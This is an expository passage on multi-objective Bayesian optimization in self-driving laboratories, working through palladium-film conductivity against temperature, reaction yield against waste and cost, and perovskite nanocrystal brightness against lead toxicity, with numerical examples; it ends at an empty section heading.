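In *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*, MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2022) used an upgraded Ada for a different kind of problem. They wanted to coat plastics with palladium, a metal that conducts electricity well, without a vacuum chamber. They used combustion synthesis, in which a palladium salt and a fuel react when their solution is heated, leaving a metal film. Earlier work had needed 250 °C, which is too hot for many plastics, but films made at lower temperatures usually conduct less well.

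The software chose the blend of two fuels (glycine and acetylacetone), the ratio of fuel to oxidizer, the concentration of the solution and the oven temperature, between 180 and 280 °C. One robot mixed the solution, dropped it on glass and heated it. A second carried the sample to an X-ray instrument that measured its palladium content, which the software used to estimate the film's thickness. Thickness and conductance together gave the conductivity, so thickness no longer had to cancel out. The researchers ran four campaigns, each with eight starting recipes that they picked and more than 50 that the algorithm picked, for a total of 253 experiments at about two an hour.

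Ada probed each film at 97 positions. To calculate the film's conductivity, the analysis discarded every position with no conductance, removed outliers and averaged the rest. A patchy film could therefore score as well as a continuous one, and only a film with no usable readings scored zero. This was a sensible way to judge a recipe, since dried droplets are uneven anyway, but it left uniformity out of the objective.

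People dealt with uniformity afterwards by spraying three of the best recipes onto hot glass instead of dropping them, making three films from each. Within the central region of each film, thickness varied by less than 5% of its average, and conductivity by less than 18%.

| Film | Temperature | Conductivity (S/m) |
|---|---|---|
| Sprayed, coolest recipe | 191 °C | 1.1 × 10⁵ |
| Sprayed, hottest recipe | 226 °C | 2.0 × 10⁶ |
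| Sputtered in a vacuum, from earlier papers | – | 2.0 to 5.8 × 10⁶ |

The film made at 226 °C conducts as well as the poorest of the sputtered films, which manufacturers deposit by knocking atoms off a metal target. The film made at 191 °C has about 1% of the conductivity of solid palladium, but more plastics can withstand that temperature.

### Choosing between the two films with a weighted sum

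Neither of the two sprayed films is better in both respects. One way to choose between them is to scalarize the two objectives, most simply with a weighted sum. Because the conductivities differ so much, it is convenient to count them in factors of ten:

score = w × log₁₀(conductivity) − temperature

The weight w is the number of degrees that a tenfold gain in conductivity is worth. Somebody has to choose w, and that choice determines which candidate ranks first.

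| Film | Score if w = 20 °C | Score if w = 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 191 °C | −90.2 | 10.7 |
| 226 °C | −100.0 | 26.0 |

The hotter film needs a temperature 35 °C higher and conducts about 18 times as well, or 1.26 orders of magnitude better. Dividing 35 by 1.26 gives a break-even weight of about 28 °C per tenfold gain in conductivity, so the hotter film wins only if a tenfold gain is worth more than that. Measuring palladium can't settle whether it is, because the answer depends on what is being coated. Someone coating a plastic that softens at 200 °C would reject the hotter film however well it conducted, but someone coating glass might hardly care about the temperature.

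The choice between conductivity and its logarithm also affects which film ranks first. Suppose the laboratory also had a film made at 208 °C with a conductivity of 0.6 million S/m. With the formula above, this film ranks first when w is between about 23 and 34 °C. If the formula used plain conductivity instead, no weight would put it first. It would beat the 191 °C film only if an extra million S/m were worth more than about 35 °C, and the 226 °C film only if the same gain were worth less than about 13 °C.

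It may still be the film somebody needs, for example to coat a plastic that survives 210 °C but not 226 °C. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of the three films dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. On a graph, optimizing a weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler towards the front from outside until it touches. The ruler can touch the parts that bulge outwards but not the dents. *Chimera* (Häse, Roch and Aspuru-Guzik, 2018) describes this as a known weakness of weighted sums, along with the difficulty of finding suitable weights.

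### Ranking the objectives with Chimera

Häse, Roch and Aspuru-Guzik, who also worked on the first Ada campaign, designed Chimera for researchers who can rank their objectives but cannot put a price on them. It still produces a single score, which an ordinary optimization algorithm can then improve. It works as follows:

1. People rank the objectives and give each a tolerance, as a percentage of the range of values that the campaign has observed.
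2. A result that misses the tolerance on the first objective gets a score based on that objective alone.
3. A result within the tolerance gets a score based on the second objective. The formula shifts these scores so that results within the tolerance come out ahead of results outside it.
4. The same procedure continues down the ranking, and the software rebuilds the whole score after each experiment.

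Suppose a campaign has made the three palladium films above and a poor one at 280 °C. If temperature comes first with a tolerance of 25%, Chimera accepts films in the lowest quarter of the 89-degree range, up to about 213 °C. The films at 191 and 208 °C qualify, and Chimera picks the one at 208 °C because it conducts better. No weighted sum of plain conductivity and temperature could select this film. If conductivity comes first with a tolerance of 10%, only the film at 226 °C qualifies.

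Percentages are convenient because researchers don't need to know the possible values in advance, but they make the ranking of good films depend on the bad ones. If the poor film had been made at 240 °C instead of 280 °C, the range would have been 49 degrees and the limit about 203 °C. The film at 208 °C would have exceeded that limit, and the one at 191 °C would have ranked first. Researchers who know that their plastic fails at 210 °C should set that temperature as a constraint.

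Häse and colleagues used six sets of mathematical test functions to compare Chimera with an earlier method that uses such absolute limits. In a simulated grid search, Chimera came closer to the preferred trade-off on four sets, did about as well on one and slightly worse on another. They also applied it to a simulated robot that samples a chemical reaction, ranking the strength of the detector's signal first, a small sample second and speed third. The software can change the ranking during a campaign, but it optimizes for only one preferred compromise at a time.

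### Mapping the whole front

For the palladium campaigns, MacLeod and colleagues chose to map the Pareto front before picking a film. All four campaigns showed the same trade-off between temperature and conductivity, and the recipe for the best conductivity changed along the front. Below 200 °C, good films needed mostly acetylacetone as fuel, while at higher temperatures glycine-rich blends also reached the front.

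To map a front, an algorithm needs a measure of how good a whole set of results is, such as hypervolume. The researchers first choose a reference point, which gives the worst value of interest for each objective. With two objectives, each film covers the rectangle between its result and that point, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once.

The two sprayed films can be compared using a reference point of 280 °C and 0.1 million S/m. The film at 226 °C is 54 degrees cooler than the reference and its conductivity is 1.9 million S/m higher, so it covers an area of 54 × 1.9, or 102.6. The film at 191 °C is a further 35 degrees cooler, but its conductivity of 0.11 million S/m is only 0.01 above the reference, so it adds 35 × 0.01, or 0.35, to the area.

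The algorithm that guided Ada chooses the experiment with the highest expected hypervolume improvement, which extends the expected improvement of a single objective to several. For each round it does the following:

1. Fit a surrogate model to each objective. Temperature is trivial here, since the software sets it.
2. Predict the range of results that a candidate recipe might give.
3. For each possible result, calculate how much area it would add to the hypervolume. A result that an earlier film dominates adds nothing, and neither does one worse than the reference point.
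4. Average the added areas, weighted by their probability.
5. Run the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose candidate C would use 210 °C. The model gives it a 30% chance of 0.05 million S/m, a 50% chance of 0.6 and a 20% chance of 1.2. The first result is below the reference and adds nothing. The other two would fill the 16-degree gap between 210 and 226 °C, above the 0.11 that the coolest film already covers there. They add 16 × 0.49 = 7.8 and 16 × 1.09 = 17.4, so the average gain, weighted by probability, is about 7.4.

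Candidate D would use 240 °C, with a 50% chance of 1.5 million S/m, 30% of 2.1 and 20% of 2.4. The film at 226 °C already reaches 2.0 at a lower temperature, so D adds area only if it conducts better than that. At 2.1 or 2.4, D would extend the front over the 40 degrees between 240 °C and the reference, adding 40 × 0.1 = 4 or 40 × 0.4 = 16. The average added area, weighted by probability, is 4.4, so the laboratory runs C instead.

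| Reference temperature | Expected gain, C (210 °C) | Expected gain, D (240 °C) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 °C | 7.4 | 4.4 | C |
| 320 °C | 7.4 | 8.8 | D |

Moving the reference temperature to 320 °C reverses the choice, even though the oven never goes above 280 °C. C's gain lies between two existing films, so the reference does not affect it. D is at the end of the front, so its rectangle extends to the reference and grows when the reference moves away. A more distant reference point therefore leads to more experiments near the extremes.

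MacLeod and colleagues set the reference temperature at 280 °C, the top of the range. They set the reference conductivity at 5% of the highest value seen so far, so they didn't have to guess the scale in advance and could include a wide range of conductivities. The rule still excludes some films. In the example, the best value is 2.0 million S/m, so the reference is 0.1 million and the 191 °C film just counts. If a film made at a higher temperature reached 2.3 million, the reference would rise to 0.115 million and the 191 °C film would no longer count, even though someone working with a heat-sensitive plastic would need it as much as before.

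The researchers tested the algorithm in simulations based on their experimental data. Without measurement noise, fewer than 100 guided experiments covered more hypervolume than 10,000 random ones. Realistic noise reduced this advantage but did not eliminate it. In his thesis on both campaigns, *A self-driving laboratory for optimizing thin-film materials*, MacLeod (2022) also used simulations and reports needing ten times fewer experiments than a grid search.

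A measured front also shows only the best trade-offs that a campaign found with its own method and variables. A later project used a self-driving laboratory to optimize the spraying process itself and, according to *A self-driving laboratory optimizes a scalable materials manufacturing process*, produced palladium films with a conductivity of 4.08 million S/m, about twice that of the best sprayed films from 2022.

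### Does a Pareto front remove the value judgment?

MacLeod and colleagues write that their approach removes the need to specify preferences between competing objectives before the experiment. *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence*, a review, also credits the campaign with avoiding weights set in advance. That much is correct. Nobody told Ada how many degrees a tenfold gain in conductivity was worth, and the same data can serve people who would make that trade-off differently.

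But people had already chosen temperature and conductivity as the two objectives to trade off. The front doesn't show how well the palladium sticks to a surface, how long it lasts or what it costs. If waste or price had been an axis, as in some campaigns on chemical reactions, a film off the present front might have been on the new one. People who use a front avoid choosing the wrong weight for an objective they have listed, but they can still leave an objective out.

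The temperature axis was itself a proxy. The researchers wanted a process that plastics can survive, and their measure of this was the temperature at which they made films on glass. This is a reasonable first test because it rules out any plastic that cannot withstand 191 °C. Experiments on plastic would still be needed to show whether the remaining candidates survive the solvents and the heat of the reaction, and whether the metal sticks to them.

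Somebody also has to choose a point on the front. MacLeod and colleagues chose three recipes to spray, and a manufacturer would have to choose one. Postponing that decision is useful when different plastics have different temperature limits, because people can see how much conductivity they would gain from each extra degree before they decide. However, Häse and colleagues point out that mapping a whole front takes substantially more experiments than searching for one part of it. A laboratory with a single plastic and a known limit of 200 °C would do better to maximize conductivity below that temperature and run no experiments on hotter films.

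The final choice also gets harder as people add objectives. If a campaign produced 100 results and their ranks on each objective were unrelated, about 5 results would be on the Pareto front with two objectives, and about 44 with five. To choose among 44 undominated materials, people would still need a ranking, a set of limits or weights learned from their own comparisons.

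## Chemical reactions: yield, waste and cost

Chemists who optimize a reaction usually care about several things at once, but most of their campaigns score only the yield. Yield is the amount of product obtained, as a percentage of the maximum that could form before a starting material runs out. *Robustness under parameter and problem domain alterations of Bayesian optimization methods* (Khondaker, Gow and colleagues, 2022) defines reaction optimization as a search for the pathways and conditions with the best percentage yield. Many campaigns use flow reactors, which pump reagents continuously through a heated tube. *Bayesian optimization for chemical reactions* (Desimpel, Dorbec and colleagues, 2026) notes that these campaigns typically have a single objective, such as yield or conversion (the share of starting material that reacts).

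Yield is a convenient default objective. A chromatograph can measure it from a drop of the reaction mixture, it runs from 0 to 100% for any reaction, and it doesn't change when a supplier raises its prices. Increasing yield also tends to save money. If a reaction's yield goes from 40% to 80% with the same ingredients, each kilogram of product needs half as much of each ingredient.

The saving is less certain when the ingredients change too. Because yield refers only to the scarcest starting material, the software can use five times as much of the other reagent, a more expensive catalyst or more solvent without penalty. Yield also leaves out the reaction time and the work of separating the product from the rest of the mixture. It doesn't show whether the recipe will work in a much larger vessel, which loses heat more slowly.

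Maximizing product per hour alone can leave much of the starting material unreacted. This happened in an early campaign by Moore and Jensen, who had to add a penalty for low conversion.

### Productivity against waste

Schweidtmann, Clayton and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning meets continuous flow chemistry*, recount that episode as a reason to optimize several objectives separately. Their own study, one of the first to use Bayesian optimization on real reactions, mapped the trade-off between productivity and waste. They measured the two with

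space-time yield = mass of product / (reactor volume × time)

E-factor = mass of waste / mass of product

An E-factor of 2 means two kilograms of waste for each kilogram of product. A related measure, process mass intensity, is the total mass of materials put into a process divided by the mass of product. It equals the E-factor plus one if both include the same materials.

The first reaction attached morpholine, an amine, to a fluorinated ring compound dissolved in ethanol. The software could vary four things:

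- the time in the reactor, from 0.5 to 2 minutes
- the amount of morpholine, from one to five molecules per molecule of the ring compound
- the concentration, from 0.1 to 0.5 moles per litre
- the temperature, from 60 to 140 °C

It used the logarithms of both objectives. Cutting the E-factor from 1.6 to 0.8 therefore counted as much as cutting it from 0.4 to 0.2, although the first change avoids four times as much waste per kilogram of product.

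The reactor ran overnight and completed 68 experiments, 20 to start the model and 48 that the algorithm chose. The researchers stopped it in the morning, with 26 recipes on the Pareto front. The table shows the two ends of the front. Its last two rows are estimates based on the reported figures, the limits above and the molecular weights. In these estimates, waste includes only the starting materials that did not end up in the product.

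| | Least waste | Highest productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Space-time yield (kg per m³ per hour) | 3,650 | 13,120 |
| E-factor | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Yield | about 90% | about 97% |
| Morpholine per molecule of ring compound | 1 | nearly 5 |

A search for yield alone would have ranked the second recipe above the first. Its yield is about seven percentage points higher and it works 3.6 times as fast, but it makes eight times as much waste per kilogram of product, most of it unused morpholine. Along the front, shortening the reaction while keeping morpholine at its minimum raised productivity a lot and waste only a little. The E-factor climbed steeply only when the software added more morpholine.

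These E-factors cannot include the ethanol. A litre of the mixture weighs more than 800 grams and gives at most 113 grams of product, so counting the ethanol as waste would put every recipe's E-factor above 6. If both recipes in the table ran at the highest concentration, each would have an E-factor of about 7 with ethanol counted, and the trade-off between speed and waste would almost disappear. Leaving out the ethanol is reasonable if the plant distils and reuses it, but much less so if the plant burns it.

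Schweidtmann and colleagues also left out purification, which they acknowledged would strongly affect both measures. Their second reaction came closer to including it, because one of its objectives was the yield of an unwanted by-product. The fastest recipe made 331 kilograms per cubic metre per hour with 10.0% by-product, and the cleanest made 142 with 2.2%. Which recipe is cheaper overall depends on the cost of removing the by-product, which the campaign did not measure.

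Later campaigns included purification in the loop. Desimpel and colleagues describe one in which the instrument sampled the product only after a separator had split the aqueous layer from the organic one, so the measured purity reflected both the reaction and the first purification step. Cost has also become an objective. *A Machine Learning‐Enabled Autonomous Flow Chemistry Platform for Process Optimization* describes a system that uses the 2018 algorithm to find trade-offs among yield, cost, space-time yield and E-factor.

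### The cost of the search and the cost of the process

A campaign can involve two kinds of cost that are easy to confuse. The cost of the search is what the laboratory spends on experiments during the campaign, and the cost of the process is what a manufacturer later spends to make each kilogram of product.

A common way to reduce the cost of the search is to divide expected improvement by the cost of the experiment:

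score = EI / cost

In the opening example, candidate A had an expected improvement of 2.17 percentage points of yield and candidate B had 2.30, so the laboratory ran B. If B costs twice as much to run as A, dividing expected improvement by relative cost lowers B's score to 1.15 and leaves A's at 2.17, so the laboratory runs A. The laboratory would still run B if it cost up to about 6% more than A.

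This rule can favour cheap experiments that offer little expected improvement. An experiment that costs a hundredth as much as A outranks A even if its expected improvement is just 0.022 points. On some problems, the rule does arbitrarily worse than the best possible strategy.

Dividing by cost changes which experiments the laboratory runs, but the objective is still yield. If B had the highest yield, the software would recommend it no matter how much it would cost to run in a factory. Chemists who want a cheap process have to change the objective, for example to yield per dollar of ingredients, or add the cost of the process as a second objective.

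### A search that counts the price of ligands

Schoepfer, Weinreich and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-informed Bayesian reaction optimization*, set out to reduce the cost of the search. They studied reactions that use palladium catalysts, for which the laboratory has to buy ligands, molecules that attach to the metal and tune its behaviour. Their method subtracts a penalty instead of dividing. For one experiment with one ligand, it amounts to

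score = EI − λ × (highest EI / average price) × price

The price is zero if the laboratory already has the ligand. The weight λ sets how much price lowers a reaction's score, and the researchers usually set it to 1. If A uses a ligand the laboratory already has and B needs a new one of average price, B's penalty equals the highest expected improvement, 2.30. B's score drops to zero, so the laboratory runs A. Once the laboratory has bought B's ligand for any reason, the penalty disappears and B ranks first again.

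The researchers tested the method on published data, so the software looked up results instead of running reactions. The first dataset held 1,728 measurements of one reaction run with twelve ligands. The software began with the results for a cheap ligand that performed worst overall, then chose experiments in batches of five. The baseline was ordinary Bayesian optimization, which was not given price data.

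On average, the ordinary search passed 99% yield after 25 experiments and $1,592 of spending. The cost-informed search needed 40 experiments and $1,156. Schoepfer and colleagues report this as 38% less, but the $436 saving is 27% of what the ordinary search spent. The saving is about $29 for each of the 15 extra experiments, so a laboratory that spends more than that per experiment on labour and instrument time would have spent more overall with the cost-informed search. Someone who already knew the answer could have reached the best result for $144.

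The second dataset covered four amines, with about 90 reactions each. The table shows the average spending needed to reach a yield of 70%.

| Amine | Ordinary search | Cost-informed search | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aniline | $2,474 | $1,124 | $1,350 |
| Morpholine | $2,105 | $2,105 | $0 |
| Phenethylamine | $2,170 | $142 | $2,028 |
| Benzamide | $2,144 | $690 | $1,454 |

The cost-informed search saved no money for morpholine because a high yield required the best ligand, which was also the most expensive. For phenethylamine, it reached a perfect yield with no new ligands by using a different base, which was cheaper to buy.

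The ordinary search was a weak baseline here because it bought every available compound right after the first batch, which few chemists would do. Desimpel and colleagues add that the advantage on this dataset depends on stopping at 70%, because both methods eventually buy everything if they continue. They also object that a baseline without prices may skew the comparison, and would prefer to treat cost as a second objective, which would show chemists what each extra point of yield costs. But a campaign pays for a ligand only once, while a factory has to keep buying it, so researchers would still have to choose which of the two costs to use.

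Schoepfer and colleagues distinguish between a low-cost search and a low-cost process, and say their method is for the first. Their simulations assumed that a ligand never ran out once the laboratory had bought it, so the software could recommend a recipe with an expensive ligand over one with a cheap ligand to gain one percentage point of yield.

Saving money on the search can make the resulting process more expensive. On the first dataset, the cost-informed search cost $861 less than the ordinary one over 100 experiments, but left two ligands unbought. If one of those ligands would have saved a factory $1 per kilogram of product, a factory making 10 tonnes a year would have missed $10,000 in savings in the first year. For a chemist who needs 50 milligrams of a compound once, the search is nearly the whole expense, so the method makes good sense.

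The cost of the search also affects when to stop. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* proposes a rule that weighs the quality of the best result against the total spent on experiments, so that a laboratory does not keep paying for improvements worth less than they cost.

### Campaigns that included cost, waste or scale

When researchers include the cost of the process, the recommended starting materials can change. Nambiar and colleagues, whose work Desimpel and colleagues review, optimized the first step in making the cancer drug sonidegib for yield, productivity and cost. Over 30 experiments, fluorinated starting materials gave higher yields, so a campaign for yield alone would have chosen them, but the chlorinated versions were cheaper.

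*Machine Learning-Driven Optimization of Continuous-Flow Photoredox Amine Synthesis* reports a search for the trade-off between yield and cost in a light-driven reaction. It identifies the amount of catalyst as the main influence on cost, even though the reaction needs little of it. The flow process was about 25 times as productive as the same chemistry in batches, although productivity was not an objective.

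A limit on the search space can replace a second objective. Desimpel and colleagues describe an electrochemical campaign in which Naito and colleagues first allowed between 2 and 3 electrons per molecule of starting material. The search found conditions with a 90% yield, but only 63% of the electric charge went into making the product. The researchers then lowered the upper limit to 2.1 electrons and searched again, reusing the earlier data. The new conditions gave an 88% yield, and 87% of the charge went into the product. By these figures, the new conditions needed about 30% less charge, with a yield two percentage points lower.

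In a recent campaign on an enzyme-catalysed reaction, Clayton and colleagues first mapped the trade-off between the product and an impurity, then used it to set the weights for a second search that could also change the solvent. The second search reached a 94% yield with less than 5% impurity in 2-methyltetrahydrofuran, a more sustainable solvent than the usual dioxane. The objective did not include sustainability, but the chemists had put this solvent among those the search could choose from.

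Researchers more often calculate process mass intensity after a campaign than use it as an objective. In *Automated optimization of a multistep multiphase continuous flow process for pharmaceutical synthesis*, Boyall and colleagues (2024) made paracetamol in two linked steps, with yield as the objective. Optimizing both steps together took 12 experiments, versus 20 for one step at a time, and greatly reduced process mass intensity. According to Desimpel and colleagues, Boyall's team calculated the process mass intensity afterwards, and part of the improvement came from using a more concentrated solution.

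Drug companies also report such work, but in less detail. ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *PMI prediction and Bayesian optimization* (2024) describes how Bristol Myers Squibb predicts process mass intensity from past large-scale syntheses while its chemists are still choosing a route, and later uses Bayesian optimization to choose the reaction conditions. A year later, the same green-chemistry award went to Merck and the software company Sunthetics for a system that optimizes cost and material efficiency. The announcement, ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Algorithmic Process Optimization (APO) for Pharmaceutical Development* (2025), says the system uses less material and selects non-toxic reagents, but gives no example of a recipe before and after optimization.

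There is even less evidence on scale-up. Desimpel and colleagues found that large-scale applications remain rare, partly because manufacturers need robust, traceable models of a process and Bayesian optimization builds its model from few data. In the clearest success they report, Kondo and colleagues optimized the synthesis of a sulfur compound at the 2-gram scale. The recipe gave yields of 81 to 87% at scales up to 100 grams without further adjustment, and it used less of two reagents than before. Scale was not part of the objective, so the campaign could not favour recipes that would scale well, and the researchers tested this afterwards.

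### Yield first, economics later

Many chemists would argue that yield is the right objective for a first campaign. Early in a project, nobody knows what the ingredients will cost by the tonne or whether the product will be needed at that scale. Most candidate drugs never reach production, and a detailed cost model for a reaction with a 5% yield is wasted effort. Yield data also remain useful when prices change. If the laboratory has recorded the amounts of everything it used, chemists can later calculate the ingredient cost of every recipe without running another experiment.

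That calculation covers only the recipes that the campaign tried, and a search for yield spends most of its experiments where yields are high. This hardly matters if the best recipe just uses too much of a reagent, because chemists can reduce the amount in a few further experiments. The limitation matters more when the campaign has chosen between different ingredients. Suppose a fluorinated starting material costs $200 per mole and gives a 95% yield, while a chlorinated one costs $100 and gives 70%. Per mole of product, the fluorinated material costs $211 and the chlorinated one $143. The chlorinated material is cheaper at any yield above about 48%, other costs being equal. A search that puts yield first would drop it early, and later reducing the amounts used in the fluorinated recipe would not make up the difference.

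The order can also fail when one reaction uses the product of another. In a two-step synthesis by Clayton and colleagues, the first reaction could stop at a simple product or go on to form an extra ring. The chemists had expected the product with the extra ring to be the better intermediate, and optimizing the first step alone would probably have maximized it. Measurements after both steps showed that the simple product gave a better overall yield and needed less acid.

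Chemists can avoid some of these failures without building a full cost model. *BoTier* (Haddadnia, Grashoff and Strieth-Kalthoff, 2025) presents a method for objectives ranked in tiers, similar to Chimera. With yield in the first tier and cost in the second, a search could look for recipes that yield more than 80% and then for the cheapest of those. In the example above, it would still reject the chlorinated material, because its 70% yield is below the threshold. A threshold of 65% would allow it, so chemists need at least a rough idea of prices before setting the threshold.

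## Perovskite nanocrystals: optical quality and toxic lead

Toxicity is harder to include in an objective than cost, because a chemist can look up the price of a ligand, but no catalogue gives a single figure for how harmful a substance is. Metal halide perovskite nanocrystals are a good test case because the best-studied ones contain lead.

These nanocrystals are semiconductor particles a few nanometres across that absorb light and emit it again in a narrow band of colour. They could be useful in displays, LEDs and solar cells. In caesium lead bromide (CsPbBr₃), swapping bromide for chloride shifts the emission towards the blue, and swapping it for iodide shifts it towards the red. Campaigns usually optimize three optical properties:

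- the emission wavelength, which sets the colour
- the linewidth, which is the width of the emission peak at half its height (a narrower peak gives a purer colour)
- the photoluminescence quantum yield, which is the share of absorbed photons that the material emits again

According to *Synthesizer*, a paper on growing such crystals, it is still difficult to make emission narrow, bright and tunable all at once.

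Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University has built several self-driving laboratories for this purpose. NC State's *Meet Rainbow* (2025) describes one of them, Rainbow, whose robots run up to 96 reactions at a time and up to 1,000 experiments a day. Users choose a target property, such as a wavelength, and how many experiments to run. Rainbow then looks for recipes that produce nanocrystals with a high quantum yield and a narrow linewidth at the chosen wavelength.

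### One droplet at a time

A smaller system from the same group shows in more detail how people set up such a search. In *Programmable Light-Driven Color Tuning of Perovskite Quantum Dots*, Jha, Mukhin and colleagues (2025) used ultraviolet light to change the colour of finished CsPbBr₃ nanocrystals. The light breaks up a haloalkane, a small molecule that contains chlorine or iodine, releasing halide that replaces bromide in the crystals. Dichloromethane supplied the chloride and 2-iodopropane the iodide.

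The software could vary the light intensity, the concentration of nanocrystals, the amount of haloalkane and the reaction time. Each experiment went as follows:

1. Pumps combined the ingredients into a droplet of about 10 microlitres.
2. The droplet moved back and forth under the lamp for the chosen time.
3. Spectrometers recorded how much light the droplet absorbed and emitted.
4. A program extracted the wavelength, the linewidth and a proxy for quantum yield, and passed them to the optimization algorithm.
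5. The system rinsed its tubing with dimethylformamide, toluene and the haloalkane.

The proxy was total emission divided by absorbance at 365 nanometres, the wavelength of the lamp. Without the division, a droplet could have scored higher just by containing more nanocrystals. Jha and colleagues checked the proxy against absolute quantum yields from a benchtop instrument and found a strong correlation (R² above 0.97).

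The algorithm was a version of the one that guided Ada's palladium campaigns, adapted to noisy measurements. It gave a score of zero to any recipe whose predicted wavelength was more than 2 nanometres from the target colour, and scored the rest on quantum yield and linewidth. If the target was 460 nanometres, a recipe with a predicted wavelength of 463 scored zero, however bright it might be.

The researchers ran campaigns for six colours. Each began with five recipes spread across the search space, and the algorithm then chose fewer than 30 more, so the six campaigns took about 200 experiments at most. The table gives the approximate linewidths of the best recipes for four of the colours, with the widths in nanometres calculated from those in electronvolts.

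| Target wavelength (nm) | Halide added | Linewidth (eV) | Linewidth (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | Chloride | 0.120–0.125 | 22–23 |
| 570 | Iodide | 0.12–0.15 | 31–39 |
| 600 | Iodide | 0.14–0.16 | 41–46 |
| 650 | Iodide | 0.10–0.12 | 34–41 |

Jha and colleagues then ran the best recipes in continuous flow, making 50 to 250 millilitres a day. The colour, linewidth and quantum yield stayed the same without further optimization.

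### Lead, solvents and waste

The objective that Jha and colleagues describe consists of the three optical properties, and the only constraints are the colour window and the allowed range of each input. Neither the objective nor the constraints include a term for lead, solvents or waste.

Adding a term for lead to the objective would have made little difference, because every recipe started from the same lead-containing crystals and the reaction replaces only the halide. The software could have reduced the lead in a droplet by using fewer nanocrystals, but each crystal would still have had one lead atom for every three halides. People had to choose another material to get rid of the lead.

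Adding a solvent term to the objective might have changed the recipes. In the standard recipe that the researchers used to test reproducibility, dichloromethane, a probable human carcinogen, made up about a quarter of the droplet by volume. More light or a longer reaction might partly make up for less dichloromethane, but the objective did not reward the software for using less.

The researchers reduced waste through equipment design instead. They estimate that their reactor uses about 100 times less material than a batch reactor. They also reported reagent and energy use for the continuous runs, after they had used the campaigns to choose the recipes.

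### Taking lead out of the search space

The same group had already tried a lead-free material, caesium copper iodide (Cs₃Cu₂I₅), in *Autonomous nanomanufacturing of lead-free metal halide perovskite nanocrystals* (Sadeghi, Bateni and colleagues, 2023). They chose it because lead's toxicity hinders large-scale use. They didn't need a toxicity score because none of the ingredients contained lead.

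The software could vary the reaction temperature and six flow rates. The team first ran 60 experiments, 51 of them chosen by the software, to learn how the recipe affects brightness. They then tested three acquisition functions with ten experiments each. Using expected improvement, the software found the brightest sample in six experiments. The best sample from a random search was about 20% dimmer.

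Brightness here meant the height of the emission peak, a proxy for quantum yield. Unlike the later proxy, peak height did not correct for the number of nanocrystals, so a recipe could score higher by making more of them. Adding copper iodide increased both the peak height and the amount of product. The researchers found a linear correlation between peak height and absolute quantum yield, which supports the proxy, but the best sample had a quantum yield of only about 17% after purification.

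In a follow-up, *A self-driving fluidic lab for data-driven synthesis of lead-free perovskite nanocrystals*, Sadeghi, Mattsson and colleagues (2025) added zinc iodide to the recipe and reached about 61%. They also changed the synthesis method and switched to a proxy that used absorption as well as emission, so the zinc may not account for all of the improvement.

Lead-based crystals are still brighter than the copper material. *Autonomous robotic exploration of deep-blue perovskite NCs achieving near-unity PLQY* reports quantum yields close to 100% for lead-based crystals that emit below 465 nanometres, near the copper material's emission at 450 nanometres. The platform in that paper purifies its crystals before measuring them, because a crude mixture can have very different optical properties from the finished material.

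Removing lead also meant that the researchers could no longer control colour. The copper material emitted at about 450 nanometres whatever the recipe, so it could not replace the green, orange and red crystals from the lead-based campaigns. Its kind of emission is also usually broad, which is a drawback in a display. Because they could not tune the wavelength, the researchers dropped it from the objective.

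The group has since moved on to more complex materials with PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory that optimizes flat nanocrystals containing up to six elements (NC State, 2026). Perovskite-Info's *AI-driven microfluidic platform accelerates discovery of bright lead-free perovskite nanoplatelets* identifies these nanocrystals as lead-free.

### Four places for toxicity

People can deal with toxicity by excluding a substance from the search space, setting a hard constraint, adding a term to the objective, or screening the results afterwards.

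**Exclusion** is the simplest approach. It requires people to know in advance which ingredients are harmful and to have alternatives, so it covers only the harms they thought of. The 2023 copper campaign still used octadecene as a solvent and pumped a perfluorinated oil through the reactor at the same rate as the ingredients. Such oils can persist in the environment for a long time if they escape. An exclusion list also doesn't cover harmful by-products of harmless ingredients. And it can be too strict, for example if lead would be acceptable in a sealed industrial detector that the manufacturer takes back.

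**A hard constraint** needs a limit on a quantity that someone can measure or predict. It lets the software consider any ingredient as long as the result passes, but if the quantity is badly chosen, a material can pass without serving the limit's purpose. EU rules limit lead in most electronics to 0.1% by weight of each uniform material. Pure caesium lead bromide is about 36% lead, so it fails. A plastic film with 0.2% of these nanocrystals by weight contains about 0.07% lead and passes. But if that film has to be ten times as thick as a 2% film to give enough light, the display contains as much lead as it would with the 2% film, which fails.

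Measuring toxicity directly is slow, so a campaign would often have to rely on a predictor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are toxic, and a predictor catches 80% of the toxic ones while wrongly rejecting 20% of the harmless ones. Of the 740 candidates that pass, 20 are toxic, or about 3%. But the campaign selects for brightness. If half of the 100 brightest candidates are toxic, as might happen when lead makes crystals brighter, the same error rates mean that 10 of the 50 that pass will be toxic, or 20%. The predictor may also be less accurate for new materials, because it was trained on known ones. Predictors trained on dissolved molecules may miss effects of a nanocrystal's size and coating.

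Making toxicity **a term in the objective** requires deciding how much performance to give up for lower toxicity. Suppose chemists score blue emitters by quantum yield in percentage points, minus a fixed penalty for lead. Lead-based crystals reach about 100%, so the copper material from 2023 would score higher only if the penalty exceeded 83 points, and the 2025 version only if it exceeded 39. A penalty of 50 points would therefore have favoured lead in 2023 and copper in 2025, even though lead's toxicity had not changed.

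When there are several hazards, people also have to decide how to combine their scores. If solvent X scores 9 out of 10 for fire hazard and 1 for harm to unborn children, and solvent Y scores the reverse, both average 5. But removing every source of ignition from the laboratory makes only X much safer. Reporting the hazards separately preserves this difference but leaves more objectives to trade off.

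In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues note that an aim such as sustainability has to become something measurable in the short term, such as a toxicity score, material use or waste, and that each measure raises its own questions. They also warn that adding up correlated measures can give some properties too much weight. For example, using less solvent would also reduce waste and carbon footprint, so an objective that included all three would partly count the same reduction three times.

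**Screening afterwards** allows slower and more reliable tests, because only a few samples need them. It works well if most candidates pass. If each candidate independently has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 60% chance that none of the ten best will pass. In the six lead-based campaigns, every recipe tried would have failed a test for lead, and the laboratory would have had to start again with another material.

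### Laboratory staff and users of the product

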